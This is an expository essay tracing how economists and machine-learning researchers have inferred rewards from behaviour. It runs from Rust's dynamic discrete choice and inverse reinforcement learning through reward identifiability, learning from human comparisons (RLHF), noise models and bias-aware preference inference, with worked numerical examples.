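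Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the consequences. (Rust is the same economist, four decades on.) Let s be the current state, here the engine's mileage, and r(s, a) the reward for action a without the shock. Let β, the discount factor, be the weight on next month relative to this month. If the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero, then

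Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′)

V(s) = log(sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a)

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(Q(s, k)) over all actions k).

Q is the long-run value of an action, and V is the value of a state before the month's shocks arrive. Without shocks, V would be the highest Q, and the first two lines would form the standard Bellman equation of planning theory. The logarithm smooths that maximum. The last line is the logit choice rule with long-run values in place of immediate utilities.

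For example, suppose a garage has two kinds of engine, fresh and worn. Keeping a fresh engine costs nothing and keeping a worn one costs 1, and any engine that is kept will be worn next month. Replacing either kind costs 2 and provides a fresh engine next month. With β = 0.9, the equations give V(fresh) = −4.04 and V(worn) = −4.74. For a worn engine, keeping is therefore worth −1 − 0.9 × 4.74 = −5.27 and replacing is worth −2 − 0.9 × 4.04 = −5.64. The manager replaces a worn engine 41% of the time and a fresh one 20% of the time. A manager who ignored the future would replace a worn engine only 27% of the time.

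Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, runs this calculation inside a search. The outer loop tries a set of costs. The inner loop starts from any guess at V and recomputes it from the equations until it stops changing. This always converges because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β, which is less than 1. The resulting probabilities give the likelihood of Zurcher's actual decisions under those costs, and the outer loop adjusts the costs to increase it. The method has to solve the whole planning problem again for each new set of costs, which becomes very slow when there are many states.

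Extending the model from single choices to sequences added an assumption about risk. The dynamic model averages the value V over uncertain futures, so its logit utilities must also describe which gambles people accept. It therefore assumes expected utility theory, including the independence axiom, which people's choices between Allais's gambles violate. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) made the same assumption.

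### A second start in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a reward that the designer supplies. In chess the designer can award 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but nobody knows how to write down a reward for driving well. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) proposed learning the reward from behaviour. Arora and Doshi note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that Russell also hoped to model humans and animals this way, and his references include studies of how horses change gait and how bees forage.

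The paper that introduced the problem to machine learning cites two works by economists who were already working on it. One is Rust's 1994 essay on whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality, and the other is Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of how to estimate firms' demand for labour. Rawat and Rust describe the two fields as having independent origins. That may be true of their algorithms, but these citations connect the machine learning work to earlier economics.

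Control engineers had started even earlier. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked under what conditions a given rule for steering a linear system is optimal, meaning that it minimises some quadratic cost. Rawat and Rust trace inverse optimal control, a separate tradition, from that question to its merger with IRL in the 2010s.

Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described every reward function that would make it so. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal because all actions are then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This gives a usable answer, but there is no reason to expect a person's actual preferences to have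 that property.

Abbeel and Ng showed in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that a program can imitate an expert without finding the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for driving might include speed and distance from other cars. The total reward is then the same weighted sum of each feature's total over time, with later moments discounted. A program that matches the expert's feature totals therefore earns the same total reward, whatever the weights are.

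Real drivers are inconsistent, and neither method explained why very well. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced a probabilistic version. They started with a prior distribution over rewards and updated it on the expert's actions, using the logit rule for the probability of each action. According to Rawat and Rust, the values in this rule come from the standard Bellman equation, without shocks. The model therefore assumes that a person plans as if every future decision will be perfect, but makes mistakes when acting. In the garage, such a manager replaces 48% of worn engines, compared with 41% in Rust's model with the same rewards.

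Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began from the data instead of from a theory of the person. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average feature totals of a group of drivers. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The argument for doing so, which goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is that any other choice builds in something the data do not support. If actions have certain outcomes, the result is

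P(route) proportional to exp(total reward of the route)

where the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the weights are whatever makes the totals match.

This is Luce's rule with whole routes as the options, so Debreu's objection applies to it. Two routes that differ by a single side street count as two separate options, like the red and blue buses, and together they take too much probability from a route along a different road. The method still worked well on taxi journeys in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust put its accuracy at nearly 80% of paths on journeys not used for fitting, although this figure depends on how much of the predicted route has to match the actual one.

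When actions have uncertain outcomes, entropy over whole paths also measures the randomness of the environment, which biases the model towards risky actions. Brian Ziebart's 2010 version, maximum causal entropy IRL, measures only the randomness in the person's own choices.

### The same formula from two arguments

Rust's model and maximum causal entropy IRL give identical choice probabilities. The first step in showing this is to replace the requirement that feature totals match with a Lagrange multiplier for each feature. These multipliers are the reward weights. For given weights, Ziebart's problem is to find the behaviour with the highest expected total of reward plus entropy.

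In a decision between two actions with long-run values of 1 and 0, choosing the first with probability q gives an average value of q and an entropy of −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). The sum of the two is highest at q = 0.73, the logit probability, where it is 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31. This equals log(exp(1) + exp(0)).

In Rust's model, the person adds a Gumbel shock to each action's value and takes the action with the higher sum. This is again the first action 73% of the time. The chosen action's value averages 0.73 without the shock, and its shock averages 0.58 because the person is more likely to choose an action when its shock is high. The total is again 1.31. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models' choice probabilities and totals match for any number of actions. Since the models give each state the same value and the same choice probabilities, they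 satisfy the same smoothed Bellman equation and assign the same probability to every sequence of decisions.

Researchers discovered this link several times. Mohit Sharma, Kris Kitani and Joachim Groeger noticed it in 2017 and used it to bring a faster econometric method into IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors included all three, showed that the two fields' methods also produce the same estimates when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both methods then adjust the weights by the gap between observed and predicted feature totals. The group believed it was the first to make the connections explicit, but *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) credits a 2020 paper by Tien Mai and Patrick Jaillet with proving that the models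 of behaviour are equivalent. In *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, O'Briant (2024) knew of only one earlier attempt to connect the fields, the 2021 paper.

### What a helpful machine should do

Researchers who used the same formula disagreed about why people's choices vary. Rust attributed the variation to utility that the analyst cannot see, while Ramachandran and Amir attributed it to the person's error. Ziebart's derivation does not depend on either explanation, because it uses entropy to measure how little the analyst has assumed. Later work in reinforcement learning added entropy to the objective itself, as though people liked to vary their behaviour. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choices.

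The difference matters as soon as a machine acts on the estimates. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 73% of mornings and the coast road on the rest, so that the logit utilities are 1 and 0. A self-driving car could let the commuter choose each morning, always take the motorway, or pick at random with the commuter's own frequencies. The average value to the commuter is:

| Explanation of the coast-road mornings | Commuter chooses | Always the motorway | Random, same frequencies |
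|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons the analyst cannot see | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Mistakes | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| A taste for variety | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The car should ask which road to take if the commuter takes the coast road to run errands there, but take over if the commuter takes it by mistake. Choosing each road as often as the commuter does works as well as the best alternative only if the commuter values variety for its own sake. If the commuter has errands, a car that does this will usually pick the coast road on the wrong mornings.

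Zeng and colleagues describe another account, in which choices vary because working out the best action takes effort. On this account, too, it would be better to let the car decide, since that spares the commuter the effort. The record of 73 mornings in 100 fits all these accounts equally well, and later work proved more generally that behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference.

### What noise reveals about the size of rewards

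O’Briant used simulations to show that the source of noise also affects how much an analyst can learn. A simulated agent moves around a grid of 25 cells. The centre cell pays 1, the cells to its left and right pay 0.95, and all others pay −1. In one condition the agent is subject to shocks like those in Rust's model, though drawn from a normal distribution. In the other, which O’Briant calls wind and attributes to the early IRL papers, the agent takes the best action with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves at random. O’Briant then tried to recover the payoffs from 1,000 observed moves, 20 times over. The average estimates for the cells that pay 0.95 were:

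| Method | Preference shocks | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's nested fixed point | 0.94 | −0.87 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Ng and Russell's method | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The 0.95 in the bottom row makes Ng and Russell's method look better than it is. In O'Briant's version, the method can return only −1, 0 or 1, and it happened to return 1 in 19 of the 20 runs. Rust's method failed under wind, which is unsurprising because it assumed preference shocks when there were none. But the two IRL methods also did badly, even though O'Briant gave them the correct wind strength.

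An agent with preference shocks often picks an action that is nearly as good as the best but seldom picks a terrible one, so how often it picks each action shows how much the actions differ in value. Wind, by contrast, pushes an agent towards good and bad actions equally often. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the agent with preference shocks much more consistent but does not change the behaviour of the agent pushed by wind.

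An agent's moves in wind can reveal more than the order of its payoffs, contrary to O'Briant's conclusion, because wind makes every move a gamble. In another of O'Briant's grids, an agent in a 30% wind mostly gives up a payoff of 50 that lies next to cells with a penalty of 1,000. This behaviour puts an upper limit on the payoff relative to the penalty, in the same way that choices between lotteries determine von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The overall scale of the payoffs still can't be recovered from moves in wind. In Rust's model, that scale comes from the assumed size of the shocks.

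### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even with the right model of noise and unlimited data, behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward. An observer of the garage learns two numbers, the probabilities of replacing a fresh and a worn engine, but there are four rewards to find. In general, with S states and A actions, there are S × A rewards to find but only S × (A − 1) independent probabilities.

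The missing information has a precise form. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (average of Φ(s′) over the possible next states s′).

Over the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the additions are Φ(s₀) − βΦ(s₁), then βΦ(s₁) − β²Φ(s₂), and so on. When they are summed, everything cancels except Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person started. No action can change it, so behaviour stays the same. Ng and colleagues described this in 1999 as reward shaping. Kang recounts that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved for dynamic discrete choice in 2002 that two rewards produce the same behaviour only if they differ in this way, and that Haoyang Cao and colleagues published the counterpart for IRL in 2021.

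One member of this family is the logarithm of the observed choice probability. If r(s, a) = log P(a in state s), the exponentials of the rewards in each state add up to one, so V is log 1 = 0 everywhere and future value does not affect the choice. The logit rule then returns exactly the observed probabilities, so this reward fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates it.

Economists usually choose among the candidates by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang calls this an anchor action and describes how to recover the rewards in three steps. Suppose the analyst studying the garage knows that replacement always costs 2.

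1. The log odds of the actions in each state give the differences between their Q values.
2. The value of a state equals Q for the anchor action minus the logarithm of that action's probability. For a fresh engine this means V(fresh) = −2 + 0.9 × V(fresh) − log 0.203, so V(fresh) is about −4.04. The same equation for a worn engine gives −4.74.
3. Subtracting the discounted future value from Q leaves the reward. Keeping a fresh engine comes out at 0 and keeping a worn one at −1, which are the true values.

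Kang regards the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict the preferences a model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Kang is right about behaviour in the original environment, because the model can match it with any anchor. However, the model's predictions for a new environment can depend on which anchor is chosen.

Suppose the company's workshop deteriorates and its rebuilt engines are as worn as the ones they replace. Replacement now achieves nothing, and only the manager's unseen reasons keep it going. One analyst predicts the change using the log-probability reward. Another wrongly takes keeping an engine as the anchor, with a reward of 0 for fresh and worn engines alike, and infers that replacing a worn engine costs only 0.1. Their rewards give these rates of replacement for worn engines:

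| Reward | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 41% | 27% |
| Log of the choice probability | 41% | 41% |
| Keeping an engine always worth 0 | 41% | 48% |

All three fit the original behaviour exactly. Afterwards, the log-probability reward predicts no change, and the wrong anchor predicts a change in the wrong direction. Errors in an anchor make predictions wrong only when they vary between states. An analyst who set the replacement cost to 0 in every state, instead of 2, would get every reward wrong by the same amount and still predict correctly.

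These calculations also assume that the analyst knows the discount factor and that the manager has correct beliefs about how engines wear. When the reward is already known, an analyst can sometimes infer beliefs from behaviour instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which researchers could estimate what professional tennis players believed about their serves because the players clearly wanted to win the game.

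This ambiguity undermines a common argument for IRL. Arora and Doshi argue in their survey that a learned reward should remain useful after changes in the environment that would make a copied policy useless. This is possible only if the method has separated what the person wants from how the original environment worked. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns from city traffic and drives well there, but fails on country roads.

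In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues tried to separate the reward from a shaping term Φ by fitting the two together. They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot by disabling two of its legs after training. An earlier imitation method failed completely, while a robot trained on their reward learned a new way to crawl. Their guarantee holds only if each action has a predictable outcome and the reward depends on the state alone. Zurcher's problem violates the second condition, because replacing an engine costs money that keeping it does not.

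*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that, even without an anchor, behaviour determines how much better one policy is than another in the original environment. Shaping adds the same Φ(s₀) to the total for both policies, so it doesn't change the difference between them. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same person in a second, sufficiently different environment can also determine the reward up to a constant.

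Economists have also tested such models against real changes. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study in which Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group.

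## Learning rewards from comparisons, 2005 to 2017

Inverse reinforcement learning needs demonstrations from someone who can do the task. Most adults can demonstrate driving, but nobody can demonstrate walking for a four-legged robot, and controlling its joints by hand is hardly easier. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that people also struggle to score a robot's performance numerically. They can often still tell which of two attempts was better, and in the 2010s researchers began to learn reward functions from such comparisons.

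### How paired comparisons reached machine learning

Chess players already used the Bradley–Terry model as a rating system. In the common form of Arpad Elo's system, a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated player odds of ten to one in their favour. After a game, the winner's rating rises by K(1 − P) points and the loser's falls by the same amount, where K is a constant and P is the probability of winning that the ratings gave the winner. A favourite with a 73% chance gains 0.27K points by winning and drops 0.73K by losing. The factor 1 − P is proportional to the slope of log P with respect to the winner's rating, so each game moves the ratings a small step in the direction that makes its result more probable. Stanford's online textbook on machine learning from human preferences describes Elo's system as stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

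In 2005 Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft brought the formula to neural networks with RankNet, which scores web pages for a given search query. They trained it on pairs of pages, modelling the probability that one page belongs above the other as the logistic function of the difference in their scores. Researchers later trained reward models with the same loss. The search engine only had to sort the pages, though, so the size of the gap between neighbouring pages' scores didn't matter.

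From 2009, Yisong Yue, Thorsten Joachims and others studied dueling bandits, in which a program repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one a user prefers. Researchers in this field did not have to assume that each option has a score. The Stanford textbook mentions several definitions of the best option. A Condorcet winner beats every rival more than half the time, a Borda winner has the highest average rate of winning, and a von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that no single option beats more than half the time. When preferences are circular, as they were for some of Tversky's students, there may be no Condorcet winner, but the other two still exist. Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise, and most researchers who combined it with comparisons went back to scores.

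The immediate forerunner of today's method was preference-based reinforcement learning. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. In 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework, and Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli presented a program that asked for comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. The experiments were small. Christiano, Leike and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that Akrour's group assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features and worked on robots with four degrees of freedom, while Wilson's group simulated the human answers by drawing them from its own model. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied comparisons to robotics in 2017 with a method that also chose which pairs to ask about.

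### Clips of behaviour

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, made the approach work at a much larger scale. Their system has two neural networks, a policy that chooses actions and a reward model that predicts a reward for each moment. Three processes run side by side:

- The policy practises the task, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
- The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from this practice and sends pairs of them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
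- The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

The program trains several reward models on different samples of the answers, then chooses the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most.

Let R be the sum of the predicted rewards over a clip. The model of the person is

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

which is the logit rule with clips as the options. Training minimises the loss

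−log σ(R chosen − R rejected), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)),

added up over all answers. If the reward model puts the chosen clip one unit ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the clips level, the loss is 0.69, and if it puts the chosen clip one unit behind, 1.31. A tie counts as half an answer each way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as maximum likelihood estimation of a choice model. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, it reduces to logistic regression on the differences between features. That is the two-option case of the method McFadden devised for the highway department's routes.

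*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) prints the loss with the sign reversed, as log(1 + exp(r chosen − r rejected)). The exponent should be r rejected − r chosen. A model trained to minimise the printed version would learn to give high scores to whatever raters rejected.

Christiano's team changed the formula in one respect. Under the plain logit rule, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in reward grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. The team therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, so that

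P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(R₁ − R₂).

For clips five units apart, the probability of picking the better one drops from 99.3% to 94.4%. A single mistaken choice on such a pair then adds 2.9 to the loss instead of 5.0, so it distorts the rewards less.

The paper cites four works for its model of choice. It attributes the formula to Bradley and Terry's 1952 article and to the "Luce-Shephard choice rule", for which it cites Luce's book and a 1957 article by the psychologist Roger Shepard on how responses to one stimulus carry over to similar ones. It also compares rewards with Elo's chess ratings. The reference list includes no economists, so it omits Marschak, McFadden, Rust, von Neumann and Morgenstern. It also omits Thurstone, Tversky, RankNet and the work on dueling bandits. The paper's citations therefore trace the formula to psychology and statistics. The paper explains the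 constant 10% as human error and does not discuss the economists' interpretation, in which apparently random choices reflect differences between people.

### What the comparisons achieved

The team tested the system on benchmark tasks with a known reward, which it hid from the system, and measured how much of that reward the trained policy earned. The team also taught the system three behaviours for which nobody had written a reward.

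| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, equal or better results on some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Success |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Success for much of the time |

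Each answer took three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Contractors supplied most of the answers for the benchmark tasks, and the authors taught the new behaviours. In the Atari games, training with human answers often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer answers from a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The system did worse than ordinary training on Space Invaders and Breakout, even with simulated answers. With human answers, it never cleared the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. In Enduro, it beat a standard method trained on the game's real score, because raters rewarded progress towards overtaking as well as overtaking itself.

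The team also tested whether comparisons worked better than scores. On the robotics tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the totals vary so much in size that they are hard for a network to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. When the team collected all its answers at the start instead of throughout training, the results could be bizarre. For example, one Pong policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on endlessly.

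### Where the spacing comes from

A chess federation uses scores to predict results, and a search engine uses them to sort pages. Reinforcement learning also averages them across possible outcomes. Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%. The fitted scores are then one unit apart, say 2, 1 and 0. If the system must choose between a course of action that certainly leads to B and one that leads to A or C with equal chances, it treats them as equally good because both have an average score of 1.

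Nobody asked the raters about that gamble, although expected-utility theory uses such questions to place B between A and C. If a rater would give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C only when the chance of A was at least 90%, the theory puts B nine-tenths of the way from C to A. The fitted scores put it halfway. The same rater could have given the answers that produced those scores, because how often someone prefers A to B does not determine what risks they would take to get A. Lambert and colleagues write that the expected-utility theorem in theory justifies constructing reward functions, but they doubt that real preferences meet its conditions.

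If raters never choose among gambles, the spacing of fitted scores comes from the noise in their choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of this noise at one, which makes the size of the raters' errors the unit of reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) conclude that, with unlimited data, raters whose errors follow the logit model reveal more about the reward than raters who make no errors. If everyone always prefers A to B and B to C, the data show only the order of the three, not the distances between them. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choices among gambles would determine the reward well enough for practical purposes, up to its scale and a form of shaping that does not affect behaviour.

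How much the assumed noise matters depends on the answers. Suppose A still beats B 73% of the time, but B beats C 94% of the time. Three assumptions about noise then imply different attitudes to risk:

| Assumed noise | Chance of A, otherwise C, that is worth as much as B | Predicted rate at which A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 73% | 97.7% |
| Thurstone's normal noise | 72% | 98.5% |
| Logit with 10% random answers | 80% | 94.7% |

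An allowance for pressing the wrong button thus makes the system noticeably more cautious, although the raters' answers are the same in every row.

Comparisons of clips can also show how far apart rewards are, even without noise in the raters' choices. Because the model adds up rewards over time, a rater who is indifferent between a clip with B twice and a clip with A once and C once values B exactly midway between A and C. Repetition over time plays the role that probability plays in choices between gambles. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments the choices of perfectly consistent raters determine every reward up to a common scale, while in others they determine little more than the order. A single written answer cannot be divided into parts like this, so its score has to be inferred from noise in the raters' choices.

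*ResponseRank* (2025) defends the usual reading that differences in learned utility measure how strongly people prefer one option. It argues that larger differences push choice probabilities towards 0 or 1, so a model that predicts the probabilities well must have learned the differences. This follows if strength of preference is the only thing that makes a choice easy. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a counterexample in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerously wrong advice. The rates of agreement are the same, so the model assigns both pairs the same gap in reward, although the medical improvement matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum add that data sets usually contain only one answer for each pair, which is too little to estimate its rate of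 agreement. A network has to infer the rate from similar pairs.

Their example also shows why gambles matter for a system that only answers questions. Its developer does not know which question will come next, so choosing between versions of the system means choosing between gambles. One version may be better on medicine and the other on spelling. Two developers could agree on the better answer to every question but disagree about which version to release, because they weigh the questions differently. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can serve both developers if it receives only the winner of each comparison.

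As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. This took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In a test with versions that differed on only three questions, training on the amounts favoured the version a labeler preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on plain comparisons. The gain is real, but prices are not a neutral measure either, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals showed, and the labelers paid no real money. The distribution of amounts is also more sharply peaked than a logistic curve, which Whitfill and Slocum treat as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This evidence is weak, because the spread of amounts depends on which pairs are in the data as well as on noise.

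### Judging decisions instead of results

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, questioned a different assumption, that people judge a clip by the reward collected in it. For example, suppose a vehicle loses one point per step until it reaches its destination, five steps away. It loses two points in a clip where it moves two steps towards the destination and also in one where it moves two steps away, so the standard formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip. Most viewers would prefer the clip where the vehicle moves towards its destination, just as the Enduro raters gave credit for catching up.

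In the alternative model, people judge a clip by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible play. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − (reward collected in the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that the best play would earn from that point on. The vehicle starts at V = −5. Two steps in the right direction cost 2 and leave it at −3, so the regret is 0. Two steps in the wrong direction cost 2 and leave it at −7, so the regret is 4. The logit rule applied to these numbers gives the first clip a 98% chance of being the preferred one.

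When results are uncertain, the model measures each action by its average result, so buying a lottery ticket remains a poor decision even if the ticket wins. Suppose a safe action pays nothing, while a risky one wins a prize or loses 10 points with equal chances. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 points and worse if it is 9. Perfectly consistent raters who judge results give the same answers in both cases, because they prefer a win to no payoff and no payoff to a loss. Raters who judge decisions prefer any clip of the risky action when the prize is 11, even one that ends in a loss, and prefer the safe action when it is 9. Knox and colleagues, who cite von Neumann and Morgenstern for this distinction, prove that unlimited answers based on the quality of decisions always determine which behaviour is best, while answers based on collected reward may not.

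One of their proofs concerns the reward's zero point, which comparisons do not determine. If the vehicle earned one point per step instead of losing one, comparisons between clips of equal length would come out the same, but the best policy would be to drive around forever. Christiano's team avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes from its tasks, although its stated reason was that the end of an episode reveals information about the goal.

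To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online, taught them the costs of driving a delivery van around a grid, and collected 1,812 comparisons from the 50 who showed that they understood the task. The average loss on answers not used for fitting was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the standard one, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model more often produced a nearly perfect driver when there were few comparisons, and both models always did when there were many. However, every move had a predictable result, so the participants never judged a gamble. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

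Economists have their own regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982. In it, people feel regret when they learn that the option they rejected would have paid more, and they choose partly to avoid that feeling. The theory can account for Allais's gambles and for circular preferences. Knox and colleagues, who cite none of these economists, use "regret" in a standard reinforcement learning sense, to mean the shortfall of an action from the best one. This regret gives each clip a single number, so it cannot produce stable circular preferences.

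A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by collected reward. The program then learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that as the reward. The distinction matters less for language models, because two complete answers to the same question start from the same point and finish the task, and in that case the regret formula reduces to the standard one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that the predominant way of training language models on comparisons can be derived from either model. If A, B and C are written answers, their scores under the regret model are therefore still 2, 1 and 0.

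### Dropping the noise distribution

In December 2025 an econometric answer arrived. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that

P(A over B) = F(r(A) − r(B))

where F is an unknown curve that never falls as the gap grows. Econometricians have estimated models of this kind since the 1970s, and Kallus cites them from McFadden's 1974 chapter onwards. The simplest of the three proposed methods adapts one that Stephen Cosslett published in 1983. For each candidate policy, it works out the gaps in reward that the policy implies, finds the rising curve that best fits the answers, and records how probable the answers then are. It keeps the policy with the highest figure.

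This can work without a known curve because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Stretching large gaps more than small ones would break that rule, so if a question has at least three possible answers and the comparisons are varied enough, the data determine all the gaps up to a common scale. In the example where B beats C 94% of the time, the three assumptions predict different results for A against C, and enough such comparisons would show which curve is closest. Kallus tested the methods on simulated data and on a language model, as a proof of concept, and found them robust when the noise is not logistic.

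The method would not change the first example. If A beats B as often as B beats C, the two gaps are equal under any curve that always rises, and B is still valued the same as an even gamble between A and C. Kallus also keeps the assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every question and pair of answers. So if raters reject a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice equally often, both still receive the same penalty.

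## Allowing for human bias, 2015 to 2022

The logit rule treats a person's mistakes as random. Someone who prefers tea will occasionally order coffee by accident but will order tea more often, so a long record still shows the preference. But people make some mistakes consistently. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes mistakes are random will correctly predict that this person will smoke again but wrongly infer that they want to.

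Evans and colleagues approached the problem from cognitive science. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum had published an account, called inverse planning, of how people understand one another's actions. It is the same idea as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), except that the observer is a person, and people readily allow for ignorance and weakness of will. Evans and colleagues designed their inference to allow for both.

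### A doughnut on the way to lunch

They model weak will as hyperbolic discounting, which they took from the psychologist George Ainslie and from economists including David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. A reward that arrives after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person switches to the $100. Rust's model of Harold Zurcher cannot produce this reversal, because it multiplies value by the same factor for every month of delay.

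Evans and colleagues apply the idea to a walk to lunch. In a simplified version, Alice values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 24. The direct road passes a doughnut shop after three minutes and reaches the café after five. With k = 1 and delays in minutes, when she sets out the doughnut counts as 10/4 = 2.5 and the café meal as 24/6 = 4, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 10 and the café meal, still two minutes away, as 24/3 = 8, so she goes in and has the doughnut.

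Beth has the same preferences and impatience, but she knows what would happen at the door, so she takes a seven-minute detour that avoids the shop. At the start, the café by this route is worth 24/8 = 3 to her, more than the 2.5 for the doughnut she would otherwise end up eating. O'Donoghue and Rabin call Beth's type sophisticated and the other type naive.

Evans and colleagues' map has a second branch of the doughnut shop, in another direction and slightly closer to the start than the one where Alice eats a doughnut. If she had known about the closer branch and just wanted a doughnut, she would have gone there. So if she knew about it, the café must be worth more than about 15 to her, or she would not have set out for it, and less than 30, or she would have walked past the shop. If she did not know about it, she may have chosen the doughnut because she loves doughnuts.

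The algorithm evaluates these explanations together. It starts with a uniform prior over the utilities, the person's beliefs, the impatience k, the amount of logit noise and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or consistent. It then updates on the observed walk. In one test, the person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour like Beth's. The algorithm gave a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

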